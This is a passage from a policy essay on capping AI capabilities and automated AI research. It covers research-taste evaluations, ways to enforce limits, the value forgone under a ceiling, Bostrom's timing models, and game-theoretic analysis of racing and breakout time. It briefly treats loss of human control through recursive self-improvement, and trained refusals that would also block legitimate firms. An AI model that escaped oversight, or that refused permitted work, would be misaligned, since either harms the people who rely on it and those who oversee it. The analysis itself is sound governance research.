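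The test left out some of what researchers do, because it supplied the problems and a quick, clear measure of success for each. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure on four problems, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to establish the effect. The experts were also better at telling real gains from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

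Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature, and it found no new component in them or in the experts' submissions. A few days with one chip may be a poor setting for inventing anything.

Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had done badly. The increase between the two models is more informative,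 though it still relies on Claude as the judge.

Anthropic also argues that AI research could accelerate greatly even if Claude never acquired good judgement. Breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, a limit that kept judgement out of commercial agents would still allow much of the acceleration, as would a ban that covered only full automation.

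Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* suggested that Anthropic's account might be bluster, and noted that only weeks earlier the company had called its Mythos model too powerful to release. Anthropic benefits when people believe that its agents are extraordinary. Naam complains more specifically that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's on how agents perform in real work. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's agents are further ahead or its examples are more carefully chosen. But these doubts are mostly about how far automation has gone. TasteVal, which does not depend on Anthropic's account, also found the two skills in one commercial model.

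### Customers without enough chips

Another reply is that, even though the product and the research tool are the same, nearly all customers lack the computing power to do anything dangerous with it. The costs support this. Jaffe and Sherburn price an H100 at $2.50 an hour, so the 40 hours of chip time in a TasteVal attempt cost $100. By the earlier estimate, training Mythos would take about 430 million chip-hours, which would cost over $1 billion at the same price. A company that buys coding agents for its programmers can afford to run small experiments but not to train a frontier model.

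AI progress also depends on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest. A customer with many agents but few chips could therefore pursue only the algorithmic improvements, which account for less than half of that growth. Discoveries from small experiments may also fail at full scale. For example, Anthropic's agents developed a method for supervising stronger models, but it failed when Anthropic tried it on its production models.

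This reply works for software firms, hospitals and most universities, but not for rival AI developers, large cloud companies and governments, which can buy the same agents and already have the chips. A small group could also discover a better training method and sell it to one of these organisations, or publish it. A limit that relies on customers' lack of chips would therefore have to apply to the organisations that have them.

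### Limiting use inside AI companies

A limit could also restrict how AI companies use agents in their own research without restricting the sale of agents. Amodei's proposed waiting period works this way. While it lasted, someone could still use the new model to rewrite Bun.

A rival could buy a permitted coding agent and use it for forbidden research. If the rule bound only the company that made the agent, Anthropic could not use its newest model for its own AI research, but OpenAI could pay to use it for the same purpose. The rule would therefore have to cover everyone who does frontier research, whichever company's agents they use. It would also have to cover contractors, or a company could hire an outside firm to run its agents.

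That still leaves rivals who haven't joined the agreement or who intend to cheat. Companies could refuse to sell to these rivals, and governments can force companies to refuse. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. But such an order blocks a Canadian hospital as well as a Chinese AI laboratory, and the laboratory has more reason to get around it by buying through another company.

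A seller could instead try to recognise forbidden research from customers' requests. This is hard because "make this training script faster" is a reasonable request from a firm that trains a spam filter, and a rival could divide a large project into many such requests. The amount a customer uses coding agents is a better clue. AI researchers at OpenAI spend as much as $23,000 a day on them, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Few ordinary programmers would spend that much, so a seller could ask its heaviest users what they are working on. However, some would have innocent reasons, such as a big software rewrite, and a careful rival would spread its work over many accounts.

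Companies could also train their agents to refuse certain kinds of AI research. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 already refused one of the eight TasteVal problems. But a refusal broad enough to stop a determined rival would often also stop the many businesses that train small models of their own. None of these checks would help with open-weight models, because a rival can run its own copy where no seller sees the requests, and can train the refusals away.

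Limiting how AI companies use AI for their own research would also affect their commercial agents, because those agents run on frontier models. An engineer who makes Claude better at fixing customers' bugs may also be making it better at AI research. The company could keep selling its agents under the limit, but people would have to do more of the work of improving them, so customers would see slower progress.

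### Ability, use and access to compute

A limit could therefore apply to agents' ability, to their use in frontier research, or to the compute that people and agents can use for experiments. A limit on ability might forbid any agent with a time horizon longer than a week. A limit on use might forbid agents from leading research on frontier models. A limit on compute would require permission for any experiment above a certain size, without restricting the agents themselves. The table shows how each limit would affect three kinds of organisation.

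| Limit on | Ordinary software firm | University | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Keeps agents below the cap but gets no better ones | Also loses better agents, in every field that uses code | Cannot build or use a better agent, even for safety research |
| Use | Can buy any agent, perhaps after an identity check | Can use agents freely, unless its AI research counts as frontier research | Can sell its best agents, but people must lead its main research |
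| Access to compute | Notices nothing unless it trains large models | Can let agents run small experiments without permission | Can automate its research, but needs permission for large experiments |

A limit on ability is the only one of these that would work without anyone having to know what people do with their agents. That would make it useful against a rival who buys a permitted product for forbidden research. But it is also the broadest, because rewriting an old banking system takes nearly the same skill as rewriting a laboratory's training software. The objection that coding and AI research are one capability, if correct, is mainly an argument against this kind of limit.

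A limit on use would burden ordinary firms the least, but it would depend the most on laboratories' honesty, because an inspector would have to find out whether people or agents had led each project when the same agents were also working on commercial products. A limit on compute would be easier to check, but a laboratory could comply with it and still have thousands of agents looking for better algorithms in small experiments.

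Governments could combine these two by restricting automated research only at organisations with a large amount of computing power. A software firm or a university department would fall below the threshold and could use agents as it liked. A frontier laboratory would have to keep people in charge of its main research, including its small experiments, and so would a rival with a large cluster, even if it bought its agents from someone else.

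The threshold would be hard to set for mid-sized experiments. The training run for Mythos may have used ten million times as much chip time as a TasteVal attempt, so there is plenty of room between a student's project and a frontier model. But 1,000 H100s for a week would cost about $420,000 at the same price, which a start-up could afford. If experiments of that size are enough to discover methods that work in frontier models, the threshold would have to be low enough to include many start-ups and some universities. The frontier companies have the best evidence on whether they are enough, and have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

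## How much value lies below a superintelligence limit

How much a society would give up by limiting AI capabilities depends on where the benefits of AI come from. Some need only wider use of existing models, which many firms, schools and hospitals have barely begun to use. Others come from specialised systems for science and medicine, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The rest would need superhuman general ability, or AI research done much faster than people can do it. Supporters of a narrow limit want to postpone only this last group.

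### Tools and slow adoption

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2023), who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, and to build AI tools instead. Developers could still combine two of these qualities, with great care. For example, a program that plays Go better than anyone and a brilliant general model that only answers questions would both be lawful.

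In "Engineering the future", a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence. He argues that people have hardly begun to use the models they have, and that many of the most capable systems, such as those for speech, images and scientific prediction, are narrow. Medicine already has biologists and chemists, who need better tools more than replacements. Aguirre admits that cures would come later and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks the delay is justified because a society that waits can still build superintelligence once that is safe.

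Aguirre's gate might be stricter than a limit on superintelligence. The coding agents of 2026 are general, work for hours unaided and match experts at many tasks, so the gate could block products already on sale. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 podcast *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*, Aguirre still argued for purpose-built tools under human control, backed by legal liability and limits on access.

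The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect a small loss. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but gradually. In slides of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), after a year of very fast progress in AI. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to hold society back more than the models' abilities do.

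Their best evidence comes from software. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. These companies still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. Narayanan expects the same in other fields: AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people will do the work between tasks that is hard to write down. If so, society could spend many years learning to use the models it already has, and a limit on superintelligence would give up little value in the meantime. Narayanan also considers full recursive self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence, because full recursive self-improvement would remove the human work that keeps people in control.

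*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, grants that the impacts may arrive slowly "at first" but objects that a gradual start doesn't guarantee a gradual continuation. A ceiling could also make a cause of slow adoption permanent. If a hospital holds back because a model makes too many mistakes, it needs a better model, and more time with the old one won't help.

More time helps in some cases. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), a guest post for Anthropic, the physicist Matthew Schwartz writes that academic scientists often feel a gap between what AI models can reportedly do and what the models do for them. He got further by letting Claude look for problems that suited it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that proved applicable to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first the connections were often correct but uninteresting, and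 Schwartz needed experts in each field to steer the work toward questions they cared about.

### Where research slows down

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, counted more than 2,600 specialised AI systems and found that scientists use them about as much as they use coding assistants. Scientists use general models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones for predictions and data in their own field. The study describes the two as complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is available. A ceiling on general models would therefore reduce what scientists can get from specialised ones.

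Some specialised systems also contain general models. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two that made news in 2026: Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which runs on the company's general model Gemini, and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Robin proposed a possible treatment for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many older people. Each system did in hours the reading and analysis that would take a research team weeks or months, but a proposed treatment still has to go through trials.

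Codreanu and colleagues also surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving seven hours means being able to do about 18% more work (45/38 = 1.18). But 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it verifying what the AI produced, according to a figure from Codreanu that Hall quotes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

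About 44% said that their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. For these scientists, an AI with better ideas would mostly add to that backlog. But the survey can't show how much a far more capable AI would help, since such an AI might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. The scientists came from online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users, and they estimated their own savings.

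Anthropic's economists tried to quantify the difference between present and future AI in *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). They analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude and modelled how much more science the same budget could produce. The estimates below come from Radar Digital's *AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026).

| Field | Output with current AI, if widely adopted | Output if AI did every non-physical step |
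|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

Chemistry gains less because physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time in the laboratory sciences. Even a superintelligence would need people or robots to do that work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

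By these estimates, most of the possible gain requires better AI than exists now. This is a stronger argument against capping AI at today's level than against banning superintelligence, because an AI could do all of a chemist's desk work without being better than the best chemists. Computer science is an exception, because an AI that did every step of research there would also be doing AI research. A narrow limit would therefore restrict AI in one of the fields with the most to gain. The estimates are not observed gains, and they leave out much of the cost of equipment and the quality of the hypotheses.

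Scientists use AI mostly for routine parts of their work. Generating ideas accounts for about 4% of scientific sessions in Claude and 2% in Anthropic's coding tool, though the scientists Anthropic interviewed considered it the most important activity for discovery. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT. It also found that 98% of the scientists surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because they think tasks will take less time.

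### The case that the largest gains lie above the limit

Dario Amodei estimates that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). The group calls itself "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of such claims but agrees with their direction.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also expects extremely rapid economic growth if AI becomes able to do most cognitive tasks far better than people. That condition is nearly the definition of superintelligence, so the growth he expects would lie mostly above the limit. But his essay also gives a reason to expect delays however capable the AI is. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation in the United States or Europe, so a drug discovered in 2027 might reach patients in 2034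 or 2035. Amodei warns that without reform AI will overload the system. He suggests that regulators accept computer predictions of toxicity and smaller control groups in trials, once these methods work. Such reforms could save patients years of waiting, and some would not require AI above the limit.

Economists' growth models show why full automation might matter so much. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. A common way to model the growth rate of technology, g, is

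g = δR / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. While people do the research, R can't grow much faster than the number of researchers for long, so growth stays moderate. If AI could do all the research, a richer economy could buy more chips and so more research. If R then grows in proportion to A, the growth rate g is proportional to A^(1−β), and growth speeds up as technology advances if β is below 1.

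This acceleration depends on AI doing *all* the necessary work. As in AI research, the work left to people limits the gain. If people must still do 40% of the economy's work at the old speed, output can rise to at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times its old level. Spread over 20 years, that increase would add a little under 5 percentage points to annual growth. This would be an enormous change by historical standards, but the extra growth would stop once output reached that limit.

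### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics has few of the bottlenecks that slow biology, so it gives an idea of what greater general ability is worth when little else limits progress. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. That month, von Hippel (2026) reported in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that Claude had completed a particle physics calculation he had set as a challenge to AI companies only a month earlier. The calculation had seemed out of reach because of the amount of computation it required.

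At least two of the autumn's results came from models that the public could not use. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) showed that computers can solve two problems faster than theorists had assumed possible: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero (3SUM), and finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network (APSP). Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. Google DeepMind's agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, used an internal version of Gemini 4 to prove a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, as Radar Digital reported in December in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...*.

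A ceiling at the level of the best public model might therefore have prevented both proofs, unless people had found them with a weaker model and more effort. A ceiling that applied only to releases would have allowed them. A ban on superintelligence might have allowed them too, because a model can surpass mathematicians at some proofs without surpassing people at most tasks. The internal models were probably not far ahead of the public ones, since Fist and Khan write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. AI is improving fast enough that moving a ceiling by less than a year's progress can change which of these results lie below it.

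The proofs' value to anyone but mathematicians is harder to judge. The 3SUM result lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992, which saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, before any overheads. It matters because theorists had built many other results on the assumption that no such improvement existed. A proof is finished once someone has checked it, whereas a predicted drug still has to work in a patient. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that more capable general models can solve problems that defeated experts, but weaker evidence that stopping those models would lead to many lost lives or much lost income.

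### What a three-year delay would cost

Suppose that AI above the limit would raise growth from 2% to 7% a year, and that a limit postpones those extra 5 points for three years. With continuous growth, output after three years is

exp(−0.05 × 3) ≈ 0.86

times what it would have been, or about 14% lower. If the economy then grows at 7% on either path, the delayed one stays 14% smaller, which puts it a little over two years behind.

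The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes a catastrophe less likely. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and people valued survival only in proportion to output, the delay would have to cut a 20% risk to about 7%, and no reduction could justify it if the risk started below 14%. But few people would consider a 14% pay cut as bad as a 14% chance of death. If they value a year of life at five times a year's income, and each extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer (logarithmic utility), the lost output is worth 0.15/5, or 3%, of the value of being alive. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points.

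People could also die during the delay whom AI would have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 186 million in three years, which is a little over 2% of the world's population. If AI above the limit would have saved all of them at once, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 5 percentage points in total to be justified. That assumption is extreme, if only because new drugs would still need trials. With these numbers, someone who puts the risk at 20% should accept the delay if it removes a quarter of the risk, while someone who puts it at 2% should reject it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but nobody has measured by how much.

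### Bostrom on timing

The figure for daily deaths comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has studied this trade-off in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to build it now or never, building it lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33%.

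A society can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delays in the simplest model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting barely reduces the risk. A three-year limit is about right if the risk is substantial and researchers can halve it every year.

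However, the simple model exaggerates the cost of short delays. To get an average of 40 years, Bostrom gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. The 170,000 daily deaths amount to only about 0.75% of the population a year, since most people are far from old age. In the model, waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (s + m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's death rate gives a P of about 19% and a delay of 8 months. The actual death rate gives a P of about 6% and a delay of 11 years. That is too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but 8 months is probably much too short.

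In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best course is to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study. This counts against a narrow limit that stops developers from building the system at all, though it assumes that they can study it without losing control of it. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause and AI then advanced suddenly when it ended.

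He counts only the interests of people now alive and says this is not enough to settle policy. Counting future generations would favour longer delays, since they would lose everything to extinction but little to a delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

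### Who bears the cost

People who are old or seriously ill lose the most from a delay, because they may not live to see it end. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A healthy 20-year-old can wait several years at little risk, and has more to lose if the technology goes wrong. Bostrom argues that the poor should also want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and more to gain from abundance.

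That assumes the abundance would reach them. Amodei worries about an economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", in which AI replaces so much human work that most people gain little from the growth. In such an economy, much of the missing 14% would have gone to the owners of AI companies, and a delay would give workers more time before they lost their jobs. Aguirre expects a limit to spare many jobs, though he thinks AI tools below it would still displace much labour over several years.

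A government could make up for some of the value lost under a limit. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that temporarily limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because talent and computing power could go into spreading AI more widely and building tools like AlphaFold. Companies might prefer to use those resources to get as close to the limit as they can, so Fist and Khan want the government to offer them incentives to do this other work instead. How much a limit harms people who are ill now depends partly on whether the government offers those incentives.

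## Competition below the limit and racing toward it

A capability limit would stop companies from competing to build anything above it. They would still compete for customers, chips, data centres and skilled staff, and to build systems just below the limit.

### What remains to compete for

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December its shares stood about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. Shareholders who pay that much expect a lot of growth, and Karpf notes that Anthropic has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion.

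Much of the American economy now depends on similar expectations. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027. Most of this commercial pressure would remain under a limit that left ordinary AI free.

Chinese and American companies already compete for the same customers. Airbnb reportedly uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, and Chinese open-weight models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. MacCarthy (2026), who gives both examples in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, wants both countries to test all models for the same dangers and then let companies compete on merit. He expects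 each country to ban the other's models on security grounds if there are no shared tests.

The gap between the two countries' models is small. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, about three months behind the best public closed models as of 3 December. In October Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The first company to reach a fixed limit might therefore have the best lawful product for only a few months. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the abilities where they lag. If they all aim at the same tests, several could soon have similar models just below the limit.

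Once their models were equally capable, companies would have to compete on price, speed and reliability, all of which depend on chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI development and argues that the United States must stay ahead of China. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had computing power equal to about 20 million H100 chips by May 2026, and the frontier laboratories used less than half of it. The laboratories could therefore keep expanding for years by winning a larger share of that computing power.

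Data centres take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two years for a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, and four to five for Meta's larger Hyperion. A company can't wait until a limit breaks down to start building, so it has a reason to build while the limit is in force.

Companies would also keep bidding for researchers. Karpf reports advertised pay of around $400,000 for entry-level jobs at Anthropic and offers of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for top engineers elsewhere. A laboratory that let these people go because the limit left them less to do would struggle to rehire them quickly.

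### Why no laboratory slows down alone

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) as a sign that each company would slow down only if the others did.

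This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by advancing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had paused. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example with two countries. Each values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If only one country advances, it gets full control; otherwise the two share control equally. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. The table shows a country's payoff.

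| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If its rival pauses, a player gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, the player gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, though each would get 2.5 if both paused. Gan chose these values for illustration, not as estimates.

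Companies face a similar problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Gan measures this risk as a cumulative hazard H, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers H by at least

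Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the month must lower H by 0.0825. If the chance of a catastrophe is 75%, that cuts it by about 2 percentage points. A rule that set one speed for all three would need H to fall by only 0.0025, because it counts the risk to all of them and nobody would gain or lose a lead by waiting.

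| | Months from automated coding to AI better than top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 55 | 12% |
| One rule sets their common speed | 69 | 6% |

The contest for the prize accounts for most of the difference in this model, partly because of the inputs Gan chose. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The model shows how commercial rivalry could produce a dangerous race, but doesn't measure how much of the real race is due to that rivalry.

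Requiring more safety work would help less than limiting speed. When laboratories in Gan's model must spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they take the extra from the computing power that serves customers, and they also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%.

### How a ceiling can become a target

A limit changes this contest, but companies may also race to reach it. A company just below the limit has the best product it can lawfully sell, and a head start if the limit is raised or collapses. Even a company that wants the limit to last has to prepare in case a rival breaks it.

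Most of these preparations could be lawful. A company could buy more chips than it needs for research, rent them to customers, and move them to training later. It could test better training methods in small experiments without using them in a large model. It could keep a trained team and a finished plan for the next model. An inspector who measured only the company's best model would see no change, even as the company became able to pass the limit much faster.

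A company could justify spending billions to prepare for a ceiling's collapse, even if collapse is unlikely. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. If the same odds apply after a ceiling collapses, the prize is worth $1 trillion, and the chance of collapse is 10%, then being a year readier than the others is worth about $22 billion (0.1 × 0.22 × $1 trillion).

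### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need to pass a limit after deciding to break it. An agreement is stable only if the others can discover the breach and respond before then:

detection time + response time < breakout time

If capability doubles every T months, breakout time is

B = T × log₂(L/C) / s

where L is the permitted level, C is the party's present level and s is how much faster than normal its research runs.

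Suppose the limit is a time horizon of 40 hours and a company stops at 20. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the company is 3.6 months from the limit. If it has saved up enough chips and methods to do research three times as fast, it is 1.2 months away.

Inspectors who visited yearly could miss either breach, because a company that started just after one visit would finish long before the next. With monthly visits, they would detect the breach within a month if they recognised it. That would leave 2.6 months to respond in the first case but only about six days in the second.

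The same formula gives the highest level at which a company could stop without making the agreement unstable. The table assumes the others need two months to respond.

| Inspection | Highest stable level at normal research speed | At three times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 7% of the limit | 0.03% of the limit |
| Monthly | 56% of the limit | 18% of the limit |

With a 40-hour limit and yearly inspections, companies would have to stay below about 2.7 hours, a tenth of what the best public model can already do. Monthly inspections would let them go up to 22 hours, or 7 if research could triple in speed. Even if the others learned of a breach at once, they would take two months to respond, so a company would have to stay below 68% of the limit at normal research speed, or 31% at triple speed.

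A company that stops exactly at the limit can pass it the same day, too quickly for any inspection to prevent. But passing it by a small amount may gain the company very little. The danger depends on how long the company would then need to gain a lead that the others could not reverse. If the limit is far below the level that would give it such a lead, companies can work right up to the limit without making the agreement unstable.

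### Why breakout time shrinks

In Gan's agreement model, two countries freeze their AI capabilities but keep building computing capacity, which doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it takes less time to catch up.

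The second column of the table below covers a follower that secretly resumes research. The third covers two equally capable countries, and for that case Gan assumes a lead is decisive once it equals 12 months of progress at the original speed.

| Months into the freeze | Months for the follower to catch the frozen leader | Months for an equal rival to gain a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
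| 12 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

A rule meant to detect cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even though neither country had visibly advanced. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start.

Deterring cheating takes less monitoring than preventing it. With a 12-month window, Gan finds that a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, given the payoffs above. But a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. If a single breach could be catastrophic, as some people fear, monitoring would have to be much closer.

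Monitoring also has to cost less than each country gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months, after which deterring a breach costs too much. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. These durations depend on assumed payoffs and costs, but the reason cooperation becomes harder to sustain is more general. As the parties accumulate computing power under a fixed ceiling, they have less time to respond to a breach.

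### Whether a ceiling removes the reason to race

The opposing argument is that companies and states race because they expect superintelligence to give the winner a decisive advantage. If a limit keeps everyone from building it, reaching the limit first should matter much less. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* adds that laboratories also have a commercial reason to slow down together. Each now has to keep raising its spending on data centres, and a joint slowdown could let revenue catch up, which would leave all of them better off.

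Gan's model of competing laboratories gives this some support. In the model, laboratories cut research from 50% of their computing power to 0.33% when speed no longer affects who wins the prize. A ceiling would have a weaker effect, since companies would still gain customers by reaching it early. But those customers could switch once rivals caught up, so the gain might last only months.

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether even the winner of an unrestricted race could completely dominate the losers. If governments came to share this doubt, they would have less reason to race, with or without a limit, and less to fear from someone else breaking the limit.

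Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology improves and fall at rate β as its rival's improves. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a single effective hazard rate.

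| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or holding back can sustain itself |
| Above (1 − g)α | Holding back can sustain itself, and all-out racing cannot |

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, both firms would prefer to hold back, but neither gains from doing so if it expects the other to race. This range is (1 − g)β wide and grows when firms take more business from each other, so commercial rivalry can sustain a race that neither firm wants.

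Restraint is harder when firms can see each other's models only after release, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. At moderate risk, restraint then lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. This is another reason to measure unreleased models.

*Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar result for firms that can stop permanently. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing forever can become self-enforcing, since stopping first just gives the other firm a lead. Both firms also race until disaster if each thinks the other is probably reckless. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but even faster detection removes this problem.

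A ceiling should therefore weaken the race when the parties expect it to last, can detect a breach in time to respond, and believe that a decisive advantage would require capabilities well above it. They will race toward it if they expect it to collapse or rise suddenly, or if they could get a decisive lead before anyone responded. A ceiling that weakens the race at first could later encourage it as computing power grows.

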